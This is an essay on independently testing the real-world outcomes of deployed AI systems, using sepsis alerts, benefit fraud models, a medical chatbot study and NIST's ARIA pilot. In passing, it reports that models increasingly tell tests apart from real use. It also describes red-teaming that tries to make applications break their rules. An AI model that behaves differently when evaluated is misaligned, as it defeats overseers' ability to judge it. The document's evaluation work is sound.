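# Independent Outcome Testing of Deployed AI Systems and Public Trust

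## What does it mean to test an AI system by its outcomes?

Outcome testing measures how using an AI system affects people and institutions, compared with a stated alternative, usually the practice the system replaced. Hospitals, banks, employers and welfare agencies use AI systems to rank patients, price loans, shortlist applicants and flag benefit claims. Few of the people affected can inspect these systems, and many would learn little if they could. One proposal is therefore to base public trust on outcome tests run by outsiders.

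Other industries have long done something similar. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) points out that aviation has compulsory incident reporting and medicine has safety monitoring for drugs already on the market, while AI has only the beginnings of either.

### From output to outcome

In a hypothetical example, a hospital installs an AI system to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system reads each patient's temperature, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results and computes a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on the nurses' screen. The score and the alert are outputs, the things an AI system produces.

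The alert has not yet affected the patient. The nurses may read it at once, read it late, or dismiss it as a false alarm. If they call a doctor, the doctor may order antibiotics or wait, and the pharmacy may take twenty minutes or two hours. The patient may recover, die, or suffer side effects from an unnecessary drug. These are outcomes, the things that happen to people or institutions because the system is in use. The software, the staff, the pharmacy and the rule about who must answer an alert form a socio-technical system, meaning the AI model and the people, rules and organisation through which it acts.

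In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis, and the alert fires for 40 of them, a detection rate of 80%. It also fires for 160 patients who do not have sepsis. Doctors had already begun to treat 25 of the 40 before the alert appeared, and nurses dismissed it for 9 of the other 15. It therefore changed the treatment of 6 patients, of whom one or two perhaps survived because of it. Staff also spent hours on the 160 false alarms, and some of those patients took antibiotics they did not need. The detection rate is accurate, but it does not measure any of these effects. To find out whether patients are better off, a tester has to count deaths, delays and needless treatments and compare them with a baseline, such as the same kind of ward where nurses watch for sepsis without the alert.

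Papakonstantinou and colleagues make the same distinction, though they use "outputs" more broadly, to cover benchmark scores and other properties of a model in controlled settings. They define outcomes as the real effects of deployment on people, institutions and environments over time. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) divide the effects further in *CIRCLE*, a framework for evaluating AI in everyday settings. Primary effects are a model's immediate outputs, secondary effects are changes in daily life and work, and tertiary effects, such as changes in productivity, build up over longer periods. If the hospital's nurses came to rely on the alert and looked less closely at their patients, that would be a secondary effect, and a tester who counted deaths for three months could easily miss it.

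### Deployed, independent, repeated

The proposal asks for tests of deployed systems, meaning systems in use on real people. The tester therefore examines one installation, including its staff and rules, and the finding applies to that installation. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should cover only a defined service, version, set of users and operating environment, and should not carry over automatically to another. They note that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluation. Similarly, a good result for the sepsis alert on a well-staffed ward does not show that it would work well on a ward with half as many nurses at night.

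An independent tester is one whose selection, pay, access and right to publish do not depend on the party tested. The definition names all four because a company can keep control of any one of them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the companies that build the most advanced models largely decide what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient, partly because organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. It also acknowledged that insiders have better access to the relevant material and that internal evaluation was then the more mature practice. If the vendor of the sepsis alert tested its own product, it could choose the wards and leave out a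 winter of poor results.

Testers must also repeat their tests, because a system that performs well now may not do so later. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time because the system, its users or its surroundings have changed. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), drift can occur when the incoming data shift, when users change their behaviour in response to the outputs, or when people find unplanned uses for the system. In the hospital, performance might change even though the software stays the same, for example because a new laboratory analyser reports slightly different values or because nurses tire of false alarms and start ignoring them.

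### Benchmarks, safety tests, audits and explanations

Most existing ways of checking AI systems don't measure what happens to the patient. A benchmark is a set of problems that developers use to compare systems with one another or with a fixed standard. The maker of the sepsis alert could run it on old records with known diagnoses and count how often it was right, without involving a nurse or changing anyone's care. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, object that such figures lack context. An "11% hallucination rate", the share of a language model's answers that contain invented material, rarely comes with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom or under which conditions. They add that even a correct output may take staff so long to check that it saves no time.

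Pre-release safety tests look for dangerous behaviour before anyone relies on a system. For the sepsis alert, engineers might delete a laboratory value and see whether the score silently drops to zero. Outcome testing cannot replace this work, because it might reveal such a fault only after patients had died. But pre-release results are a weak guide to what happens after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. It also reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in real tasks. Both documents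 are mainly about general-purpose models. A simple sepsis score cannot recognise a test, but it may still perform differently after release, because the patients and staff on a ward differ from those in the records its makers used to test it.

A process audit examines how an organisation built a system and how it manages it. The NTIA's list of what an audit should cover begins with whether the system is fit for purpose where people use it, but the rest is mostly about data quality, internal controls, documentation and disclosure. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) provides a scoring sheet with separate columns for process and outcomes. Under process, the assessor asks whether the team has a procedure for evaluating the model in realistic conditions, and under outcomes, whether the model's performance generalises to the real world. A team could score well on the first question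 and poorly on the second. Even the outcomes question covers only the model's performance and leaves out later effects, such as whether a patient recovers.

The list ends with two kinds of openness, algorithmic transparency and explanation. Algorithmic transparency is disclosure of how a system was built, what it uses and how it reaches its outputs. An explanation is an account of why it gave one particular output. The statistician David Spiegelhalter gave a good example of an explanation in a talk to a machine-learning conference, *Making Algorithms Trustworthy* (2018). GLADYS, a program for diagnosing stomach and bowel pain, added up points for and against a peptic ulcer, among others: 4 because food relieved the pain, 3 because the pain woke the patient at night, and minus 8 because the trouble had lasted less than a year. The evidence for an ulcer came to 28 points and the evidence against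 to 12. The program then subtracted another 8 because most such patients have no ulcer, which left a score of 8, or a 68% probability. A patient can follow every step of this calculation, but it doesn't show whether 68 in 100 such patients really have ulcers, let alone whether patients do better when their doctors use the program.

### Spiegelhalter's four phases

In the same talk, Spiegelhalter observed that common lists of what makes an algorithm acceptable include responsibility, auditability, accuracy, explainability and fairness, but omit impact, meaning the benefits and harms in actual use. He proposed testing algorithms in four phases parallel to those for new drugs, which he set out again in *Should We Trust Algorithms?* (2020). The right-hand column below shows how these phases would apply to the invented alert.

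| Phase | New drug | Algorithm | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First safety tests on human subjects | Digital testing: performance on test cases | Run the alert on old patient records |
| 2 | Estimates of efficacy and best use in selected subjects | Laboratory testing: comparison with humans, user testing | Give doctors and nurses sample cases, with and without the alert |
| 3 | Randomised trials against existing treatment | Field testing: controlled trials of impact | Switch the alert on in some wards, chosen by lot, and compare deaths |
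| 4 | Surveillance for long-term side effects | Monitoring for problems in routine use | Go on counting deaths, missed cases and needless treatment |

Digital and laboratory testing produce outputs, or judgements about sample cases. Outcome testing takes place in phases 3 and 4 (field testing and routine surveillance) because the system can change what happens to a real patient only in those phases.

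A trial published by Wellwood and colleagues in 1992, and described by Spiegelhalter, shows how misleading it can be to stop testing at an earlier stage. Over 29 months, the researchers randomly assigned 40 junior doctors in emergency departments to four ways of assessing acute abdominal pain. Twelve worked as usual, twelve filled in a structured form that required an initial diagnosis, eight had the form and a diagnostic computer program, and eight had the form, the program and feedback on their own performance. The trial covered more than 5,000 patients.

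The program was clumsy to use and right only 64% of the time, and fewer than half of its appendicitis diagnoses were correct. Doctors used it for about half their patients, often without getting the result in time, and it very rarely corrected a wrong first diagnosis. Yet among patients whose pain had no specific cause, hospital admissions and operations fell by more than 45%. Spiegelhalter suggests that the forms and the computer encouraged junior doctors to commit to a diagnosis, so they more often recognised harmless pain and sent fewer of these patients on to a ward and a surgeon.

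Anyone who had judged the program by its outputs would have rejected it. The trial does not show that the program was accurate, because the benefit came from paper forms, software and new habits together. A hospital that bought only the software might have gained nothing.

How far the comparison with drugs holds is debated, and the philosophers Ratti and Zuchowski examine it in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* One difference is that a tablet keeps its composition for decades, whereas a vendor can update the sepsis alert overnight. Kalkar and colleagues hold that a new version of a model needs a new review. Surveillance therefore matters more for software than for drugs. Schwartz and Waters find it missing from most current AI evaluation, which they liken to a clinical trial without the epidemiology that should follow. Even this comparison overstates current testing on Spiegelhalter's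 scale, where a test of a model without patients or users does not go beyond phase 1.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Good test results do not necessarily produce trust, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that producing trust is the wrong goal. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she called the aim of having more trust "stupid". The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much of it. People should aim to trust only the trustworthy. An institution cannot build trust for itself, because other people give it. It can be trustworthy, which for O'Neill means competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand, and it can supply usable evidence that it is. She thinks a sensible question about trust must specify the task. She might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus. By the same reasoning,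 "Do you trust AI?" is too general to answer sensibly, but evidence can settle a question such as "Do you trust this alert to catch sepsis on this ward?"

For most of modern life that evidence has to be indirect, because the public cannot judge a surgeon's or an engineer's work directly. O'Neill's 2009 lecture to a symposium on auditing, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, treats audits as one source of it. She says audits should reward trustworthy conduct and help outsiders decide where to place their trust, but she thinks many fail at both, as when staff attend to the boxes they must tick instead of the patient, and patients sign consent forms they cannot understand. Outcome testing has an advantage here because most people can understand that deaths from sepsis fell from 12 to 9 in every thousand patients, while few can interpret a model's error statistics. But O'Neill also warns that simple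 public measures, such as school league tables, are readable only because they rely on doubtful assumptions.

Medicine offers the best precedent for trusting something without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out its mechanism. According to *The Aspirin Test For AI?* in the trade journal Pink Sheet, Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, told Congress that regulators can do without knowing how medical AI works, provided they make very sure that it works. *Beyond Explainability* (2025) extends the argument to complex AI systems in general, arguing that checking outcomes is more feasible than checking processes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want independent certificates for AI systems, compare these systems to cars, which people trust because of how they perform in tests and on the road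 rather than because of the dealer's word.

In its strongest form, the proposal is that people affected by an AI system's decisions do not need to understand the system at all, as long as testers independent of its maker and operator keep measuring how it affects them and publish the results, favorable or not.

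## Why is disclosing how an algorithm works not enough?

The usual remedy for AI systems that people cannot inspect is to disclose how they work. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) cites a wide range of governments and international bodies that have called for more transparent and explainable AI. The argument for testing outcomes instead rests on three claims: that code and training details do not predict how a system will behave in use, that explanations of complex models can mislead, and that medicine accepts drugs nobody can fully explain once trials support them. Each claim has met objections, some of them valid.

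### What code and registers leave out

The simplest form of transparency is publishing the code, so that outsiders can see which variables a system uses and how much weight each carries. Yoo grants that this would expose a lender who fed race or religion into a credit model. But a neutral-looking variable can stand in for a forbidden one, and bias in the training data may not show in the choice of variables or their weights. The code can also make a system look more biased than it is, because a developer who wants to correct for biased data may have to use a forbidden variable openly.

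An algorithm's behaviour also depends on circumstances outside its code. Long-Term Capital Management, which traded by algorithm, became the largest hedge fund in the world. It collapsed in 1998, after Russia's debt default created conditions unlike any the algorithm had handled before. Reading the fund's code a year earlier would have shown how it traded, but not that Russia would default.

Disclosure also has a mathematical limit. In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) points to a 1953 result which implies that, for some programs, nobody can answer questions about their behaviour without running them. Programmers follow the same principle when they test a long program, though they may trust a short one after reading it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned of bugs in code that he had proved correct but never tried.

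Governments often publish descriptions of their algorithms rather than the code. Amsterdam's public register of algorithms has an entry on a model that estimates the risk that someone is illegally letting a home to tourists. In the April 2024 version, the "Performance" section explained how the developers had guarded against overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely to work on new cases, but it gave no accuracy figure. The entry also described training and instructions meant to stop staff from relying too heavily on the model, without any evidence that they worked. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman remarks that the text on performance would suit an algorithm with 60% accuracy as well as one with 99%. Readers learn what steps the developers took but have to trust that the results were acceptable.

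Canada's federal register, published in November 2025, has similar gaps on a larger scale. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed its entries on all 409 systems, from 42 federal organisations. Many entries mention no risks, limits or errors, even for tasks such as classification and summarising, where some errors are inevitable. Almost a quarter do not specify what data the system uses, and few describe how staff learn to interpret the outputs. The paper calls this "visibility without contestability". It shows that a citizen could not find out from the register whether a system works badly. It does not show that any of them does, because it studied only the entries.

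Voluntary disclosure also puts candid firms at a disadvantage. Papakonstantinou and colleagues observe that a firm that documents its system's weaknesses reveals them to regulators, plaintiffs and competitors, while a competitor that says little avoids that risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes transparency as necessary for accountability but often in need of separate verification.

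### Explanations that may not explain

Someone turned down by a system may care less about its code than about the reason for the decision. GLADYS, the stomach-pain program, could show the reasons for its results because its points were the whole calculation. Researchers call such a model interpretable. A deep neural network is far too complex to follow this way, so developers often add a second program that approximates it and highlights, for example, the parts of an X-ray that most affected the result.

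Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that using a second program to explain an opaque algorithm only moves the problem to the second program. If algorithm A sorts photographs of moles by type of skin cancer, the explaining program P might indicate that A relied on size, shape and colour. To accept this, a doctor needs some reason to think that P describes A correctly, but P may be just as opaque as A and may omit a variable that matters. Using a third program to check P would raise the same doubt.

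Doctors also have practical complaints. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe how explanations can fail when a doctor is deciding about an individual patient, and they caution against requiring explainability for AI in clinics. In *The AI/ML Wars*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo quotes their complaint that explanations come without performance guarantees and that researchers rarely test them. In cancer imaging, the 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still finds the methods unstable and insufficiently validated in clinics.

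Bad explanations can do harm. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations may make a system's wrong predictions harder to recognise, and warns that doctors may mistake a correlation for a cause. *Beyond Explainability* describes a "halo effect", in which a misleading explanation leads people to accept advice without checking it.

Some researchers defend explanations. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) concedes some of the criticisms but still considers explanation central to how people and machines work together. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help doctors justify their decisions and can make doctors and AI more accurate as a team. Researchers could test the claim about accuracy by giving the explanations to some doctors and withholding them from others. Mayo discusses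 a rule, proposed by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. Applying that rule would also require measurement, because someone would have to compare how well the two models perform.

### Trusting a record instead of a mechanism

Doctors have used other drugs besides aspirin before anyone understood how they worked. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* counts 583 novel drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2013 and 2023, and lists 49 of them, about one in twelve, as having unclear mechanisms. In a passage that Mayo quotes, Ghassemi and colleagues use the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) as their example. Scientists still offer competing explanations of how it works, but many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Ghassemi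 and colleagues want AI systems to be tested in trials too, and call rigorous validation a more direct way to achieve what people hope to get from explanations.

Some designers of early medical software wanted more than a record of good advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) quotes a requirement that an expert system justify its advice using the principles of its field, including causal ones. By that standard, doctors would have to stop using acetaminophen, because how it works is not fully understood.

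The comparison with drugs justifies trust only in AI systems that have been through comparable trials. Software, unlike a pill, can change after its trial, so the vendor has to disclose at least which version the trial covered.

Durán and Jongsma offer a philosophical basis for trusting a record, called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek had first worked out for computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. No doctor can follow the calculation, but a doctor can still have good reason to believe that the next dose is right. A run of correct doses is not enough, because it might be luck. The formal definition therefore compares two probabilities:

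P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | first results came from an unreliable process, by luck)

Four kinds of evidence can show that the process is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether a result reflects core features of the model or merely an artefact, such as a poor simplification.
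- **History:** they look at where earlier implementations succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge whether the results make sense.

The history of earlier uses comes closest to outcome testing, though even that need not include what became of the patients.

Reliability in this sense also depends on where a system is used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a system that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Their theory is supposed to work without transparency, yet they later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

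A doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's result may not be justified in acting on it. Suppose an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. To be safe, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects. A tester could measure how babies fare under each policy, but doctors and parents would still have to decide how many needless treatments to accept for each infection prevented.

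### Running a model and reading it

Shen asks how much access a person needs to judge an AI system. At level 0, people do not know the model exists. At level 1, they know about it and may see a few inputs and outputs. At level 2, they can run it as often as they like on any data, but cannot see inside it. At level 3, they can also see inside it.

Trust, for Shen, always concerns a "contract", a precise statement of what the model should do and for which cases. The sepsis alert's contract might be to catch 80% of cases among adults on general wards. A tester then estimates a probability:

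P(model fulfils the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Level 2 is enough to collect that evidence, because the tester can try any case. Level 3 only adds a view of how the model works, so interpretability is not necessary. Shen thinks it is also not sufficient for a complex model, just as a theory of how a drug works does not replace a trial.

This follows almost directly from the definitions, and Shen admits that collecting the evidence can take enormous effort in practice. A bigger difficulty for public trust is that patients and benefit claimants rarely have level 2 access to the systems that affect them, so they depend on someone who does. Even a tester who runs the sepsis model a million times will not learn whether nurses answer the alert. Shen treats trust in the people who use an AI system as a separate problem, comparing it to how one country may be confident that another's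 nuclear weapons work and still not trust it to use them well.

In *Beyond Explainability*, the legal scholars Dalit Ken-Dror Feldman and Daniel Benoliel sort systems by two properties, validity and explainability. They call a system "valid" if its outputs are reliable and consistent, although the word normally describes a test.

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Reliable, and people can follow it. Often limited to simple models or low stakes, such as a linear regression for managing stock. | Reliable, but nobody can follow it. Includes many deep-learning systems. Errors are hard to trace, so it needs rules on accountability and liability. |
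| **Not valid** | People can follow it, but nobody has fully validated it ("pre-valid"). Suitable for exploration and supervised trials, not for high stakes. | Unreliable, and nobody can see why, such as a credit score based on biased data. Needs strict checks before use, and in some cases a ban. |

For high-stakes work, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel prefer a validated black box to an explainable but unvalidated system. They warn that validation must not become an excuse for secrecy, and they would require developers to invest in explainability where it brings significant benefits at a reasonable cost.

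A system's validity can vary with where it is used, though the table makes it look fixed. Shen mentions early medical models that developers trained on one hospital's data and wrongly expected to do well at another. Such a model might belong in the top row at the first hospital and in the bottom row at the second.

### Why good results may not be enough

Buijsman criticises descriptions of process and also finds existing outcome-based transparency inadequate. Its standard format is the model card, which summarises a model's intended use and its performance, both overall and for groups such as men and women. These figures describe the model's outputs but not how staff respond to them. Staff may disregard the system altogether, as operators did in a pilot of software for detecting cardiac arrest in emergency calls. The figures also do not show how the parts of a procedure combine, and components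 that are fair separately can produce unfair decisions together.

Buijsman also objects that people have a claim to be heard. A benefits office that decides 98% of cases correctly, for example, may still owe each claimant a hearing. Research on legal and other procedures finds that people value both a chance to put their case and officials who consider their needs, and experiments with algorithms fit this pattern.

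Buijsman argues that organisations should publish the values a system should serve, how they defined and measured each one, how well the whole procedure performs on those measures over time, and how they dealt with conflicts between values. For a fraud detector, one of the values would be contestability. The organisation might report how many wrong accusations it had corrected and how much damage those accusations had done. This is still outcome testing, but it also covers how the procedure treats people.

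*The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) argues that opaque medical AI lacks quality assurance, and it describes a harder case for outcome testing. A model for sorting patients with lung infections learned to rate people with asthma as low risk. These patients were actually very ill and had done well only because they received intensive treatment, which the model did not take into account. A test on more records from the same hospitals would probably have seemed to confirm the low rating, because asthma patients did well in those records too. A field trial might have exposed the mistake, but perhaps only after staff had sent some of these patients home. A doctor who could read the rule "asthma lowers the risk" would probably have objected at once.

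Quinn and colleagues also argue that opacity restricts discussion between doctor and patient. If a program recommends the chemotherapy that prolongs life the most, a patient who cares more about comfort cannot question its reasoning. Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is offering only one option. The program could rank several treatments, and the doctor would then need to explain the treatments and their side effects, but not the algorithm. This is a good answer when doctor and patient decide together, but it does not help a job applicant whom software has rejected automatically. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

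In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue that a less accurate system that doctors can understand may leave patients healthier than a more accurate black box, because people do not always use a system as its designers intended. Testing this requires comparing patients' health, not just the systems' accuracy.

### When secrecy is a choice

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no system is opaque by nature, though most of this debate assumes that some are. The people in control of a system decided that it was fit for some purpose, so they must have had reasons, which they can disclose. Kroll imagines a credit model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may correlate with a good income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, so a proper evaluation would reject the model. A lender that skipped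 the evaluation could not use the opacity of machine learning as an excuse, and Kroll calls the use of inadequate technology malpractice.

Kroll considers careful validation and experiments more important than explaining every decision to everyone. Kroll also argues that policy should require organisations to disclose their assumptions, their design choices and their reasons for considering the system adequate.

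Some organisations may not want outsiders to examine their algorithms. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) study deliberate concealment in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent, who is supposed to act for others, can serve private interests instead. Cofone and Strandburg regard public bodies, and to some degree private decision-makers, as agents of the public. These agents usually defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the rules if they knew them, or that competitors would copy the system. These arguments are sometimes justified, but they can also be used to hide bias or carelessness, and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference.

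Cofone and Strandburg's solution starts from the system's error profile, which records how often it makes each kind of mistake and for which groups. An organisation can publish this without helping cheats or competitors. Suppose a welfare agency's fraud model misses almost no fraud but wrongly accuses one honest claimant in twenty, and one in ten in poorer districts. That pattern suggests that the agency has put protecting its budget ahead of protecting honest claimants. Cofone and Strandburg would then presume that the agency owes the public further disclosure unless it can show otherwise. It might have to tell a regulator more than it tells its competitors. But an agency with something to hide also has a motive to understate its errors, so an independent tester should measure them.

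### What each method can answer

Someone affected by an AI system may have several questions about it, and no single method answers them all.

| Question | Outcome testing | Algorithmic transparency | Explanation of one output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | Yes, compared with a stated baseline | No, only what the developers intended and tried | No |
| For whom? | Yes, if the tester records the relevant groups and includes enough people from each | Partly, by showing whom the training data left out | No |
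| Why did it fail? | Shows where and when failures occur, but seldom the cause | Often, if records of the data, design and changes exist | Sometimes, if the explanation is faithful to the model |
| Can I contest my case? | No, because an average does not settle an individual case | Partly, by showing the rules and how to appeal | Helps, if it is accurate and someone has the power to change the decision |
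| Will it work elsewhere? | Only if testers have tried it in similar places | Helps to judge how similar the new place is | No |

Testers cannot work without some disclosure. They need to know the purpose of the system. If the hospital bought the sepsis alert to save lives, testers should count deaths, and if it wanted to spare nurses some routine checks, they should also count nurses' hours. They also need to know the version and the date of every change. If the vendor lowered the alert's threshold in March, a death rate for January to June mixes the results of two systems.

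Testers also need logs of each score, each alert and what the staff did next. If deaths have not fallen, the logs may help them tell whether the alert came too late to help or came in time and nobody responded. In the first case, the vendor has to improve the model. In the second, the hospital has to change its staffing or its rules. The hospital can publish the alert's purpose and version and show testers the logs in confidence, without anyone having to publish the code. A second hospital considering buying the alert needs more information. Yoo wants developers to disclose the source and scope of their training data, which would help that hospital's managers judge whether their own patients resemble those in the data.

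## What should a test measure when people are part of the system?

The outcome of using an AI system usually depends on what a person does with its output. A nurse, caseworker or judge decides whether to act on the output, and a patient who consults a chatbot decides whether to believe it. Developers cannot fully predict these decisions, so a tester has to examine the whole system, including the people who use it.

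### Why a better model may not help

In a hypothetical benefits agency, a model flags claims that look fraudulent, and caseworkers review each flag before the agency accuses anyone. The caseworkers can catch the model's mistakes, but they also make their own:

wrong accusations = honest claimants the model flags − those whom staff clear + others whom staff wrongly accuse

Suppose the model flags 80 honest claimants a month. Caseworkers clear 50 of them and wrongly accuse the other 30, along with 5 honest claimants the model did not flag, for a total of 35 wrong accusations. The vendor then supplies a better model that flags only 40 honest claimants. Caseworkers come to trust it, check less carefully and clear only 5 of the 40, and they still wrongly accuse 5 claimants it did not flag. The agency now wrongly accuses 40 people a month, although the model makes half as many false flags.

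Staff may also ignore a system, or follow it in some places and not in others. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) reports that when Kentucky introduced risk scores for judges who set bail, white defendants benefited more than black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practice more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges' own discretion. Examining the scores alone could not have revealed this difference between judges.

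Narayanan concludes that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Even a correct prediction may not show who would benefit from help. A model may correctly rate two students as equally likely to drop out of college, one because the work is too hard and the other to run a start-up that already has investors. Academic counselling would probably help only the first.

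Human discretion can also prevent harm. Narayanan describes a post that Viana Ferguson reviewed while working as a Facebook moderator. It showed a black child in a white family, with a caption about every home needing a pet, and there was no animal in the photograph. Ferguson thought the post was plainly racist but could not persuade a manager to remove it, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and caption together. A test that scored moderators on how closely they followed the rules would have counted leaving the post up as a success.

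Tests of the model alone can still expose serious faults with little effort. Narayanan mentions Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from video. Journalists found that it gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. They did not need to track how applicants later performed at work to see that something was wrong. An unchanged score, however, would not have shown that the tool helps employers choose better staff.

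### Chatbots with and without their users

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), measured how much can go wrong in exchanges between users and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

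Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

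| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

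The first three rows show that accuracy was lost in two separate ways. A model that had the whole scenario nearly always named a relevant condition, but participants often left out important details. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and participants added more symptoms later in only 7 of those. Participants also failed to use good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly more than if they had copied the whole list.

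The models made mistakes of their own in conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Chatbot users did no better than the control group. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which participants got right only 43% of the time overall.

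Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The researchers also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients chose the best course of action 57.3% of the time, more often than people did, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or none did. Their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

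The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will too. The participants were not ill, and the study compared their answers with doctors' opinions without measuring anyone's health. On Spiegelhalter's scale this was a phase 2 test, with real users but sample cases. It is good evidence that people using an accurate model can still get the answer wrong, but it cannot show how many patients a chatbot harms or helps.

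Medical training does not necessarily solve the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone did better in both cases. In another, doctors who used an LLM diagnosed only marginally better than doctors who did not, and the LLM alone again did better.

### The ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine tests of models with tests of people using them, in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues reported on its pilot, ARIA 0.1, in November 2025. Five organisations submitted seven applications based on language models to the pilot.

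The pilot used three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner it had to respect a user's diet, and in Pathfinder it had to give accurate travel advice. These harmless tasks stood in for more serious risks. An application that reveals a plot twist, for example, might also reveal private or dangerous information. NIST tested the applications at three levels:

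- **Model testing:** usually a single engineer ran a fixed script. The Meal Planner script asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, then for versions suitable for a vegetarian, someone with a nut allergy and someone with coeliac disease.
- **Red teaming:** testers tried to make the applications break their rules, for instance by getting directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
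- **Field testing:** testers used the applications as they might in everyday life and then answered questions about the experience.

According to NIST (2025), seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot and could not always tell whether an application had broken a rule. In one set of labels, they answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times, and could not decide in 111 other cases.

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how the team combined all this material in "measurement trees". Its three examples use data from 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. Analysts convert each questionnaire answer and each annotator's label to a number from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. They combine these numbers into a score for each question, then combine the question scores into one score for the annotators and another for the testers. The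 average of those two is the score for that level of testing, and the highest score among the three levels is the overall score.

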